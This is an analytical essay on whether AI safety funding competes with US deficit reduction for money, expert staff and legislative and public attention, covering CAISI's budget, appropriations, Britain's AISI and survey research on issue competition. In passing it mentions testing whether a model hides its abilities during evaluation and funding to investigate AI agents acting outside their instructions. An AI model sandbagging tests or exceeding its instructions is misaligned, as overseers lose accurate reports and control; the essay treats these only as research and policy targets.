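Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, commented on Jones's paper at a conference. In his slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, he puts two question marks above the 0.01 that Jones uses for effectiveness. It is less clear what the government would be buying with AI than it was during Covid, when people knew what the precaution was and could estimate its cost.

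Lashkari also doubts that spending on safety can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI. Jones's model takes the growth of AI as given and lets people choose only how much to spend on protection. But most precautions that experts propose would also affect development. If a developer has to delay a new system until it passes a test, the main cost may be the delay, which does not appear in any safety budget.

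Lashkari raises a third possibility, that people may want to avoid the worst plausible outcome instead of relying on one best guess. Whether such caution favours spending more depends on what people are mainly unsure about. If they are unsure how large the risk is, they will prepare for a large one. If they are unsure whether the money would help at all, the worst case is that they spend it and the risk stays the same, which is a reason not to spend it.

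Nobody has measured, or could directly measure, how much a billion dollars of AI safety work lowers the chance of extinction. Lashkari still praises Jones for tackling the problem and warns against abandoning important questions because data are lacking. A government could start with an amount that is worthwhile even if the effect is very small, then use the results to decide whether to spend more. For example, it could count the dangerous faults its testers find before companies release their systems, though this is only indirect evidence about extinction risk.

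### Finding something to buy

A government that knows how much it is willing to pay for a result still needs to know how to get it and what the cheapest way would cost. A family might gladly pay $100,000 to cure a child's illness, but the money won't help if no treatment exists, and if a $20 medicine works, they should buy that. Jones ends his August slides by asking which strategies would be effective. He mentions slowing down while investing in safety research, or concentrating on narrow systems such as those for medical research.

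The number of trained people also limits how fast spending can usefully grow. 80,000 Hours estimates that there are roughly 1,000 such people, so $100 billion a year would come to $100 million each. Much of the first year's money would probably raise salaries or go to weak projects. Shulman and Thornley's package would spend $1 billion a year, or $1 million per person, which the field could absorb far more easily. Its largest private funder already expects to give $1 billion in 2026.

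Money can also buy things that need few safety researchers, such as computing power for tests or better security against the theft of AI models. Over several years, it can fund training for people new to the field. Jones's model spreads spending evenly over the decade, but a real programme would probably start small and grow as more people learned to do the work. Starting small would be a poor plan if the danger came in two years, because most of the money would arrive too late.

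### What 1% of GDP would do to the debt

A programme of $1 billion a year would barely affect the debt. Gilson reports that 1% of GDP, the minimum that Jones's modelling suggests, is more than $310 billion a year. CBO already projects a deficit of 5.8% of GDP in 2026. Borrowing the full 1% each year would make the deficit about a sixth larger and raise the debt ratio after ten years to about 130%, instead of the projected 120%. If the Budget Lab's estimate of how debt affects interest rates scales proportionally, long-term rates would rise by about 0.2 percentage points, which would also raise interest costs on the rest of the debt.

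Spending 8% of GDP a year would more than double the federal deficit if Congress borrowed the money. Jones's baseline of 15.8% of GDP would take about nine-tenths of current federal revenue.

At this scale, supporters have to explain where the money would come from. Borrowing makes some sense for a danger that will pass within a decade, because a moderate tax rise over many years usually does less harm than a very large one over a few. Governments borrow to pay for wars for the same reason. But the United States would be starting with debt of about 100% of GDP, and the extra debt would remain after the danger had passed. Stopping the debt ratio from rising already requires deficit cuts of roughly 2% of GDP a year. Borrowing another 1% of GDP a year for an AI programme would raise the required cuts to roughly 3%.

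Jones suggests a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train and run most AI systems, to fund safety research. The tax would make AI companies bear some of the cost of the risks they create. If it did not raise enough, Congress would have to raise other taxes or cut other programmes, and it would need to weigh the value of anything it cut against the benefits of AI safety. Martin and Pindyck showed that large programmes can also change one another's value, so Congress could not judge an AI programme of this size entirely in isolation.

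At $10 million per life, spending $310 billion in a year is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by about 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. The reduction has to be somewhat larger if the taxes or borrowing that fund the spending also slow the economy.

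## Do AI safety and deficit reduction use the same money and people?

A programme that cost 1% of GDP would compete with much of what Congress pays for. The United States spends about 30,000 times less than that on its main office for testing advanced AI systems, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Congress gave it "up to $10,000,000" for fiscal year 2026, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists $11.0 million.

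That year's projected net interest was $1,039 billion, or about $1.98 million a minute, so CAISI's $10 million would have paid about five minutes of interest.

CAISI may soon get more money. The White House asked for $28 million for fiscal year 2027, which equals 14 minutes of federal interest payments. A bill that would make CAISI permanent provides $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, or 51 minutes of interest. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he proposed that sum in committee and then withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need.

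CAISI's funding is tiny compared with the debt, but these numbers don't show what it competes with, because that depends on where the money comes from.

### How Congress divides the money

Federal spending other than interest is either mandatory or discretionary. Mandatory spending follows from standing laws: anyone who qualifies for Social Security or Medicare gets the benefit, whatever the total comes to, and Congress does not vote on it each year. Discretionary spending needs a new vote every year, and CAISI's budget is discretionary. The yearly process has four steps:

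1. The president sends Congress a request. NIST's officials first agree their part of it with the Commerce Department and the White House budget office.
2. Congress settles an overall limit for discretionary spending.
3. The Appropriations Committee in each chamber divides its total among twelve subcommittees, and each subcommittee writes one bill within its share, called an allocation.
4. The House and Senate pass the bills, settle their differences and send them to the president. If they miss the start of the fiscal year on 1 October, they need a stopgap law, or the agencies without funding have to close most of their work.

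Congress got stuck at the second step for fiscal year 2027. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) describes the overall total and its split between defence and everything else as perhaps the biggest obstacle to a deal, and notes that subcommittees can settle only so much until they know the total. By late November the House had passed three of the twelve bills and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). A stopgap was keeping agencies funded at largely 2026 levels until 11 December.

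Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reports that another stopgap is the most likely outcome and that the White House has suggested one lasting until 31 March, halfway through the fiscal year. CAISI's funding increase would have to wait until then unless Congress makes an exception. Disputes over federal spending can therefore delay AI safety work even when both parties want more of it, but the delay comes from a missed deadline and can happen without any deficit reduction.

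### CAISI's nearest rivals

The commerce, justice and science appropriations bill funds CAISI. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* totals $77.3 billion, $670 million less than in 2026. The Senate's draft, described in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, totals $81.1 billion. The table lists the largest shares of that money, along with those of the Census Bureau and NIST.

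| Billions of dollars, fiscal year 2027 | House bill | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | 24.4 | 24.9 |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| Federal prisons | 8.4 | – |
| National Science Foundation | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Census Bureau | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| NIST, including CAISI | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Whole bill | 77.3 | 81.1 |

In the *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate committee describes its task as balancing "competing priorities" with "limited resources". It lists law enforcement, national security, economic development, scientific research and space exploration as priorities. It does not list deficit reduction, although it calls the bill responsible spending.

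If the subcommittee gave CAISI Obernolte's $100 million without getting a larger allocation itself, it would have to find another $90 million, which is 0.4% of NASA's budget or 0.8% of the FBI's. If it took all $90 million from NIST's laboratories, they would lose about an eighth of their money. How painful the trade-off looks depends mostly on how far beyond NIST the subcommittee is willing to look for the money.

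The president's request would raise CAISI's budget by $17 million and lower NIST's laboratory funding, which includes CAISI, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The rest of the laboratories would lose about $132 million. CAISI's gain accounts for only about an eighth of that loss, so the White House evidently had other reasons for the cut. Still, a NIST scientist whose programme closed could fairly say that AI testing had been given priority over their work.

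If Congress abolished CAISI, the subcommittee could give the $10 million to NASA or the prisons, and the deficit would stay the same. The deficit would shrink only if Congress also lowered the subcommittee's allocation by $10 million. An increase for CAISI wouldn't add to the deficit if the subcommittee took the money from another programme in the same bill. Deficit reduction and AI safety work compete for money when Congress sets the total allocation. The House and Senate versions of the bill differ by $3.7 billion, about 370 times CAISI's funding, so the size of the allocation could greatly affect what CAISI receives.

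### Why other committees decide the debt

The Congressional Budget Office projects that Social Security, Medicare and interest will raise federal spending from 23.3% of GDP in 2026 to 24.4% in 2036, while discretionary spending falls relative to the economy. Abolishing everything funded by the House's commerce, justice and science bill, including NASA, the FBI and the federal prisons, would cut this year's deficit by only about 4%.

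To change benefits, Congress has to amend the laws that created them, which other committees oversee. Two of these committees, House Ways and Means and Senate Finance, also write the tax laws. Congress does not vote on interest payments, which depend on past borrowing and the rates lenders demand.

Large changes to taxes and benefits often go through *reconciliation*, which lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. The 2025 reconciliation act added $4.7 trillion to CBO's projected deficits from 2026 to 2035. At $10 million a year, CAISI would cost $100 million over the same ten years, or 1/47,000 of that amount.

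The separation between these routes isn't absolute, because Congress created it and can change it. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* describes how Senate appropriators moved into the ordinary defence bill nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested through reconciliation. The same reconciliation request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, over 1,600 times what the White House wants for CAISI. A deficit hawk who objects to federal spending on AI may have a good case against the $46 billion, but very little federal AI spending goes to safety work.

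Tax enforcement is probably the closest thing to deficit reduction in the yearly bills, because auditing usually brings in more than it costs. The president's request moved money away from tax enforcement, cybersecurity and standards while raising it for AI, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). But tax collectors and CAISI draw on different subcommittees' allocations, and the extra $17 million for CAISI did not require cutting tax enforcement, so the request does not show a real trade-off between debt and AI. It was also not clearly good for AI safety, because it took about $707 million from the main civilian cyberdefence agency, roughly 42 times what it added to CAISI, while criminals are using AI to break into computer systems.

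### The British arrangement

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the closest counterpart to CAISI. In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. In October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million. The Treasury did not state over how many years, so the yearly amount is unknown.

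In a Spending Review, the British Treasury sets each department's spending limit for several years. Most welfare benefits and debt interest fall outside these limits because the government cannot fix them in advance, and the chancellor changes taxes in a separate Budget. AISI therefore competes for money first with other work in its own department, much as CAISI does within NIST. A chancellor who adds money between reviews can take it from other departments, raise a tax or borrow.

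In Britain, one minister, the chancellor, oversees all of these decisions, and a government with a majority can usually get its Budget through Parliament. The chancellor can therefore weigh AI safety against borrowing more directly than any single member of Congress can. AISI's director cannot make this trade-off, because the institute cannot raise taxes or cut pensions.

The other spending the Treasury announced alongside AISI's money suggests what AISI competes with for funding. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, lists more than £415 million for AI security, including £165 million for protection against biological threats, £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, and £70 million for finding weaknesses in important computer systems. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also reports £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that act outside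 their instructions. Most of this money is for problems close to AI risk, so an extra pound for AISI could well have gone to a laboratory working on engineered pathogens instead.

More money would not solve all of CAISI's problems. Transformer reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models in June, and that no AI company or federal agency has a legal duty to act on its findings. Congress could create such a duty at little cost to the federal budget. That excludes what the tests and delays would cost companies and the wider economy.

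### What foundations give up

Philanthropists spend far more on AI safety than CAISI does. Coefficient Giving alone gave roughly $400 million in 2025, which was 40 times CAISI's budget.

A foundation that funds several causes from one budget does face a trade-off, but usually between AI safety and causes such as global health or biosecurity, and seldom fiscal policy. In 2025 Coefficient Giving spent about $400 million on AI safety and $600 million on other causes. Suppose it had moved $200 million from those other causes to AI safety without increasing its total spending. If all of that money had come from health programmes that save a life for about $3,000, about 67,000 more people would have died. Someone who supports the transfer has to believe that the extra AI safety work is worth more than saving those lives.

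Coefficient Giving's expected increase, to $1 billion in 2026, is also $600 million, so taking all of it from the other causes would leave them with nothing. Unless the foundation plans to drop every one of them, at least some of the money must be new. The donors could have given that new money to a hospital or kept it, but very little of it would have gone into the public finances. Anyone can make a voluntary gift to the US Treasury, and $1 billion would pay the interest on the federal debt for about eight and a half hours.

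The Peter G. Peterson Foundation exists to draw attention to fiscal problems, so its grants are not available for AI testing, just as Coefficient Giving's are not available for campaigns about the deficit. The two organizations compete only for donors who have not yet chosen between them.

Governments could not use some private resources for AI safety to repay debt. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which the lab can use to look for biological threats.

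### Engineers and budget economists

AI safety researchers and budget economists have mostly different skills. An AI safety researcher might train a model to see whether it hides its abilities during a test, which takes programming and experience with large models. A budget economist estimates how a change in the retirement age would affect pension spending, which takes knowledge of tax law, population statistics and how people respond to incentives. Both use statistics, but either would need years to become good at the other's job.

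Even when one person is better at both jobs, two people usually get more done by dividing the work. Suppose an engineer can run eight AI tests or write five budget studies in a year, and an economist can run one test or write four studies. If each splits the year evenly between the two jobs, they produce 4.5 tests and 4.5 studies. If the economist writes only studies and the engineer spends seven-eighths of the year on tests and the rest on studies, they produce 7 tests and about 4.6 studies.

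Economists call this *comparative advantage*, the principle that people should lean towards the work for which they give up least. The engineer gives up 1.6 tests for each study and the economist only a quarter of a test, so the economist should be the first to write studies. If each study were worth more than 1.6 tests to the country, the engineer should write them too. We can use comparative advantage to decide who should move first, but not whether a problem deserves more people. It also implies that moving experienced people means giving up a lot of their current work, which is why few of the roughly 1,000 AI safety researchers would be much use to CBO.

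CAISI competes for staff mainly with AI companies. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, told a House hearing that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He hopes to attract them for limited "tours of duty". Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. If he left, he would be much more likely to return to AI research than to take a job forecasting Medicare costs.

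Students can choose between fields more freely than people in mid-career. A student who is good at mathematics and has not yet chosen a doctorate could go into public finance or machine learning, so the two fields compete for beginners. But most of these students could also go into medicine, banking or physics, so if AI safety attracts ten of them, the study of public debt probably loses fewer than ten.

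There are some people whom both problems need:

- **Economists.** CBO already has to forecast how AI will affect productivity. Britain's package includes £23 million for an AI Economics Institute, whose staff might otherwise have worked on tax or pensions. Much of this work concerns jobs and growth, however, and does little to prevent a catastrophe.
- **Legislative staff.** An aide who works for one senator may cover both technology and the budget. Staff on the commerce, justice and science subcommittee deal with CAISI but not with Social Security.
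- **Senior officials.** Transformer names the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among those who influenced the decision to block two of Anthropic's models. His department also borrows the money that the government needs.

Few people hold such posts, but the conflict over their time matters because they make a large share of the important decisions. Hiring more engineers or economists would do little to ease this conflict.

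### Inside AI companies

Competition for staff is stronger within the companies that develop AI. In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers, equal to 15% of the estimated number of AI safety researchers, to security, reliability and privacy work. In doing so, it gave up the features or revenue those engineers would otherwise have produced.

Only some of their new work lowers AI risk. Better security can stop criminals from stealing a model, which makes misuse less likely, but fewer service interruptions mainly help customers, and privacy work protects people from a present harm. Still, the transfer shows that a company can quickly redirect a large group of skilled people when its managers decide to.

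Computing power is limited in the same way. Chips used to test a new model for dangerous behaviour cannot train its successor or answer customers' questions at the same time. A company with spare chips at night can run the tests without giving up anything else, but when every chip is busy, more testing means less work that earns money. The credits for the British lab involve a similar trade-off if they use capacity that paying customers want.

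Safety and product work can still be complements. Customers may pay more for a system that does not leak their data, and finding a fault before release is usually cheaper than withdrawing a product afterwards. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to do some safety work, but perhaps less than the public would want, because a catastrophe would also harm people who are not their customers.

These decisions have little to do with the deficit. If Anthropic sent the 150 engineers back to product work, it would probably affect public debt only through taxes on any extra profits and wages.

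### Small sums add up

People who worry about debt can fairly reply to the calculation about five minutes of interest that almost any programme looks trivial beside $1 trillion. The House's commerce, justice and science bill includes 1,226 local projects requested by members of Congress, at a total cost of $1.075 billion. The average project costs less than $900,000, or under half a minute of interest. If being small were enough to excuse an expense, all 1,226 would be excused, even though together they cost more than 100 times as much as CAISI.

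Small programmes also grow. CAISI had $10 million in 2026, the White House wants to nearly triple that, and Obernolte's figure is ten times as high. Shulman and Thornley's package would give AI safety research and governance up to $1 billion a year, about as much as the House bill gives NIST for everything except local projects. To fund a programme of that size, the subcommittee would have to make noticeable cuts elsewhere or ask for a larger allocation.

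AI safety work deserves no exemption from budget cuts, but that does not mean Congress should cut it, or that cutting small programmes would control the debt. Abolishing all 1,226 local projects and using the money to reduce borrowing would save about nine hours' worth of interest on the debt.

The yearly allocation already imposes some discipline on CAISI, because its supporters have to compete for money with the FBI, NASA and 1,226 local projects. Someone who asks for $100 million for CAISI should be ready to say which $90 million of that spending CAISI would use better, or why the country should borrow the $90 million instead.

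## Do the two issues compete for public attention and legislative time?

AI risk and public debt may compete for attention even if they do not compete for money. Congress can borrow another $90 million for CAISI, but it has a fixed amount of time before an election. A senator can attend only one hearing at a time, and an evening news programme has room for only a few stories.

Attention can mean newspaper coverage, voters' concern, or the time a legislative committee spends on a problem. Any of these can rise while the others stay the same, so evidence about one is not enough to draw conclusions about the others.

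### A limited number of places

Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, set out the theory that problems compete for a place on the public agenda in a zero-sum process, where one issue can gain only what others lose. A network newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the New York Times usually ran seven or eight on its front page. Cable channels and newsletters added material, but Zhu doubted that audiences could follow more issues as a result. Even when pollsters let people name as many important problems as they liked, respondents named at most four or five on average.

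One of the issues Zhu used to test the theory was the federal budget deficit. The others were the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession. He combined 16 national polls from June 1990 to April 1991 with a count of stories on the Times's front page and the three networks' evening news. For two issues, his model is:

change in share naming the deficit = b × (deficit news × share naming the war) − c × (war news × share naming the deficit)

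The "share" is the percentage of people who name an issue as the country's most important problem. The variables on the right side of the equation are from the previous week, and b and c measure how strongly news changes people's minds. The first term represents people who switch from naming the war to naming the deficit because of deficit stories, and the second represents people who switch the other way because of war stories.

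The deficit and the Gulf War drew public attention from each other. The deficit gained attention around the federal shutdown of October 1990, and the war gained it after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again when the allies built up their forces. But news about either issue increased the share of people who named the recession, probably because reporters explained how the deficit and the war could hurt the economy.

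Zhu concluded that competition is the norm because four of the six relationships he tested went in the direction he had predicted. Only two of the four were statistically significant, and both were between the deficit and the war. He had only 16 polls for 48 weeks and interpolated the missing weeks. If a poll records one answer per person, one issue's share can rise only if another's falls, even if nobody cares less about the second issue.

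Thirty years later, Peng and Zhu (2022) analyzed Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* and again found the public agenda "essentially competitive". Issues of material welfare were more likely to compete with one another, while issues of "postmaterialistic" values, such as self-expression, were more likely to rise together. Public debt is a material issue, but AI could belong to either group because people discuss it both as a threat to jobs and safety and as a question of fairness and privacy.

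Zhu's model also implies that an issue can't lose much public attention if few people name it to begin with. Suppose 3% of people name the debt as the most important problem and 2% name AI. If AI's share then rises to 12%, at most three of those ten percentage points can have come from the debt. The rest must have come from other issues, such as the cost of living.

### Worry and attention during Covid

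The *finite pool of worry* hypothesis holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so becoming more worried about one threat makes them less worried about others. Steven Pinker describes the same idea as a "finite budget" of anxiety. In *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk* (2006), the psychologist Elke Weber advised care in raising concern about global warming because doing so might lower concern about other risks.

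Covid offered an unusually good test because it gave almost everyone a large new worry within a few weeks. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020) drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles from December 2019 to August 2020. As Covid cases rose, people paid less attention to climate change and terrorism but worried about them more. The team's full study, *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), covered the United States, Italy and China and similarly found that as people focused on Covid, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less.

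British evidence is similar. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Meanwhile, the share of British tweets mentioning "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

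The fall in attention was larger on Facebook. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) examined every link that American users shared between August 2019 and December 2020. Climate change accounted for 0.25% of shared links on the median day before late March 2020, and 0.05% on the median day from then until early August. The number of climate links also fell, so their share did not shrink just because people shared more links about Covid. Sharing of climate links recovered for a while in the autumn, during record wildfires, and then fell again.

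Part of the gap between worry and attention may come from the way researchers measure them. Spisak and colleagues point out that people may tell a survey they still care about the climate because that seems like the right answer. The evidence on worry is also less uniform than these studies suggest. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls it mixed and cites some studies in which climate worry fell during the pandemic or during wars. Earlier research had found that climate concern fell in the 2008 recession. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has since become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. If so, a familiar problem like the debt may hold its place there better than a new one like AI.

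In the Covid data, attention to the economy and unemployment rose along with attention to the virus, much as deficit news had raised concern about the recession in 1990. When one problem becomes prominent, people seem to give more attention to problems they see as connected to it and less to those they see as separate. A story about an AI-designed pathogen would probably displace coverage of the debt, but a story about AI destroying jobs and tax revenue might increase it.

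### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The best experiments on whether AI risk crowds out another concern compare it with harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

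The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about AI's immediate dangers, and a third about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

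Participants then rated different outcomes of AI. In the first study, they judged whether AI was likely to cause each outcome or capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed two judgements, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. They used all of these questions in the third study. The table shows the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines.

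| Rating, and its scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms if they occur (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks an effect that is statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects existed, about three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance.

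The headlines made people more worried about existential harm, and most of the other results suggest that they did not make people less worried about present harms. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which is too close to significance to ignore (adjusted P = 0.051). The third study did not reproduce this fall. Judging from its reported P-value, the true effect there probably lies between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. The headlines might therefore have slightly lowered the perceived impact of present harms, but a large effect is unlikely.

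People in every group also rated AI as both more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. These results give little support to the fear that talk of extinction has taken over public opinion, at least in the first half of 2024.

Participants in the experiments read five short items once, while a newspaper reader might see such stories every week for years. They reported their opinions, but few voters write to a senator about everything that worries them. The control group read nothing, so some of the effect may come from reading anything about AI. Both kinds of harm come from AI, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI competes with debt for attention. Hoes and Gilardi also asked how important people considered other societal issues, which would be a closer comparison, but their article includes only the results about AI.

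Worries about different AI risks can reinforce one another, even while AI and public debt compete for front-page coverage. Someone who learns that engineers cannot fully control AI systems has a new reason to distrust the software that screens job applications. But news about AI gives people no new reason to worry about the debt unless the story is about the economy.

### After the warnings of 2023

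Even if a few headlines do not distract people, a long campaign might, and politicians might react differently from survey participants. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) says the distraction argument requires political leaders to focus on future AI, talk of extinction to cause that focus, and the focus to reduce efforts against present harms. It finds the argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has not fallen and has sometimes grown.

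The events of 2023 mostly fit that conclusion. The extinction statement came out in May, and in October President Biden issued an executive order on AI that also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and AI in elections. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. In 2021 it had given the group $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount roughly quadrupled.

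Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is a better example for those who fear distraction. Three of its four discussions of risks were about catastrophic dangers, and one was about democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were the best place to deal with present harms. That division is reasonable if those processes get enough attention, but ministers could have used the time they gave to catastrophic dangers to work on present harms.

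None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. Grants to the Algorithmic Justice League might have grown even faster. ChatGPT had also made every AI issue more prominent, which could hide a small crowding-out effect. Still, the evidence has persuaded at least one prominent critic. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, has said he was wrong to think the warnings would distract from present harms. In his view, groups focused on AI safety and groups focused on present harms have often benefited from each other's efforts since 2023, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

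*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the question as unsettled. It accepts Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

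### What a ranking of problems can show

When polls ask people to name the most important problem, the share naming the debt can fall even if nobody has become less concerned about it. Suppose 30 out of 100 people rate the seriousness of the debt at 8 out of 10 and AI at 7, and name the debt as the top problem. After several alarming AI incidents, they raise AI to 9 and leave the debt at 8. They now name AI instead, so the share naming the debt falls by 30 percentage points.

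Forcing people to choose between the two issues shows which one they would put first. That is useful to a leader who has time for only one. It does not show how much more important people consider that issue, whether the two compete, or where additional effort would do more good.

Survey answers about which problem is bigger depend heavily on the wording. Evensen and colleagues asked people whether Covid or climate change was the bigger threat to the future. For the United Kingdom, 43% chose Covid and 42% climate change. For the whole world, 33% of the same people chose Covid and 55% climate change. Answers about AI and debt would probably be just as sensitive to wording. A question about the biggest problem "facing the country" favours debt, which is mainly a national problem, while a question about the world favours AI.

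Poll results also depend on how the issues are labelled. Someone who chooses "AI" may be thinking of extinction, a lost job or fake videos, and only the first is clearly about AI risk. Someone worried about the debt may answer "the economy" or "government spending", so a pollster who offers "the national debt" as a choice will count more people who care about it than one who asks an open question and sorts the answers afterwards.

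### Attention in government

Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, argue that agencies, lobbyists, scientists and journalists usually supply far more information than policymakers can use, so the hard part is deciding what to act on. Policymakers ignore some information and overreact to other information, and policy tends to stay the same for long periods and then change suddenly. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* traces this pattern partly to governments' limited attention spans, which it compares to those of people.

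This account fits the debt well. Congress can ignore many similar warnings and then act in a hurry when interest rates jump, whereas a response in proportion to the debt ratio's steady rise would be a modest correction every year. AI risk could follow the same pattern, with years of small incidents and then a rushed law after a large one. The attention each problem gets in a given month is therefore a poor guide to how much it deserves.

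A legislature handles many problems at once by dividing them among committees. On most days, the House science committee can hold a hearing on AI testing while Ways and Means, the tax-writing committee, discusses revenue. Competition is stronger within a committee, where an AI hearing is more likely to displace one on space or broadband than one on Social Security. It is strongest for the time of members and aides who work on both AI and debt.

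The limit is tighter when the whole chamber must decide on a bill. Lewallen (2024), in *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, calls this a "serial shift", from dealing with many issues at once to focusing on one. In the Senate, opponents of a bill can still use up to 30 hours after 60 senators have voted to end debate. The Senate may have to go through this twice, first to take up the bill and then to pass it. A contested AI bill could take up most of two weeks, and a contested deficit bill could not be on the floor at the same time.

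Lewallen asked whether deciding one set of conflicts frees attention for others. He compared disagreement at the decision stage with the separate "views" that members attach to committee reports they disagree with. When an issue caused more conflict at the decision stage, committees also disagreed about it more. The link was short-lived, and the evidence was clearest for the environment, science and technology, and international affairs. Since AI falls under science and technology, a floor fight over AI might temporarily increase committee disputes about it. But Lewallen measured disagreement, not hours, so his results do not show which other issues lost time.

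Congress can pass AI provisions as part of bills it would have debated anyway, as it did when it included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 in that year's defence bill. AI can also take up time during a budget debate. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision restricting state AI laws from the reconciliation bill, which added trillions of dollars to projected deficits. Senators spent some of their time that week on AI, but it is unlikely that they would otherwise have used it to reduce the deficit.

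Congress spends a lot of floor time on the budget without necessarily lowering the debt. When stopgap funding is about to expire, leaders have to make time to replace it, and a separate AI bill will probably have to wait. This may frustrate someone who wants Congress to reduce the deficit as much as someone who wants it to pass rules on AI testing.

Debt has one advantage over AI safety, which is that it regularly returns to the agenda. Lewallen notes that policymakers schedule some issues to return periodically to ensure they get attention. CBO publishes regular projections, agencies need new funding each year, and Congress has to raise the legal limit on federal borrowing from time to time. AI safety has no comparable deadline forcing Congress to revisit it. A law requiring a yearly vote on AI testing standards would create one, but it would leave less time for other issues.

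### Political capital

Leaders also have limited *political capital*, the goodwill and bargaining power they use to persuade legislators to cast votes they would rather avoid. Deficit reduction takes a lot of it because almost any serious plan raises someone's taxes or cuts someone's benefits, and the people who lose usually notice sooner than the people who gain.

Suppose a Senate leader needs five reluctant senators to pass a deficit bill and promises them no more difficult votes that year. If an AI bill then needs the same five, and the vote is difficult for them because AI companies employ many people in their states, the leader has to break the promise or drop the bill. The bills then compete even if the Senate has time for both. But if the AI bill can pass without those five, the leader can pass both.

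Political capital is harder to measure than legislative hours, partly because leaders can gain it by succeeding. A popular AI law might make a president more influential in a later budget negotiation, while a failed one would have the opposite effect. Someone who says that AI rules would "use up" the political capital needed for deficit reduction should name the legislators whose votes both bills need, because the claim is otherwise too vague to check.

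### Competition or neglect?

In July 2026 Douglas Elmendorf, who directed CBO from 2009 to 2015, told the news service The Center Square that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending. The reporter's summary contrasts this with lawmakers' debates about AI safety and national security. Elmendorf himself is quoted as saying only that Congress is "definitely behind" on the fiscal side, which doesn't show that safety has crowded out the budget.

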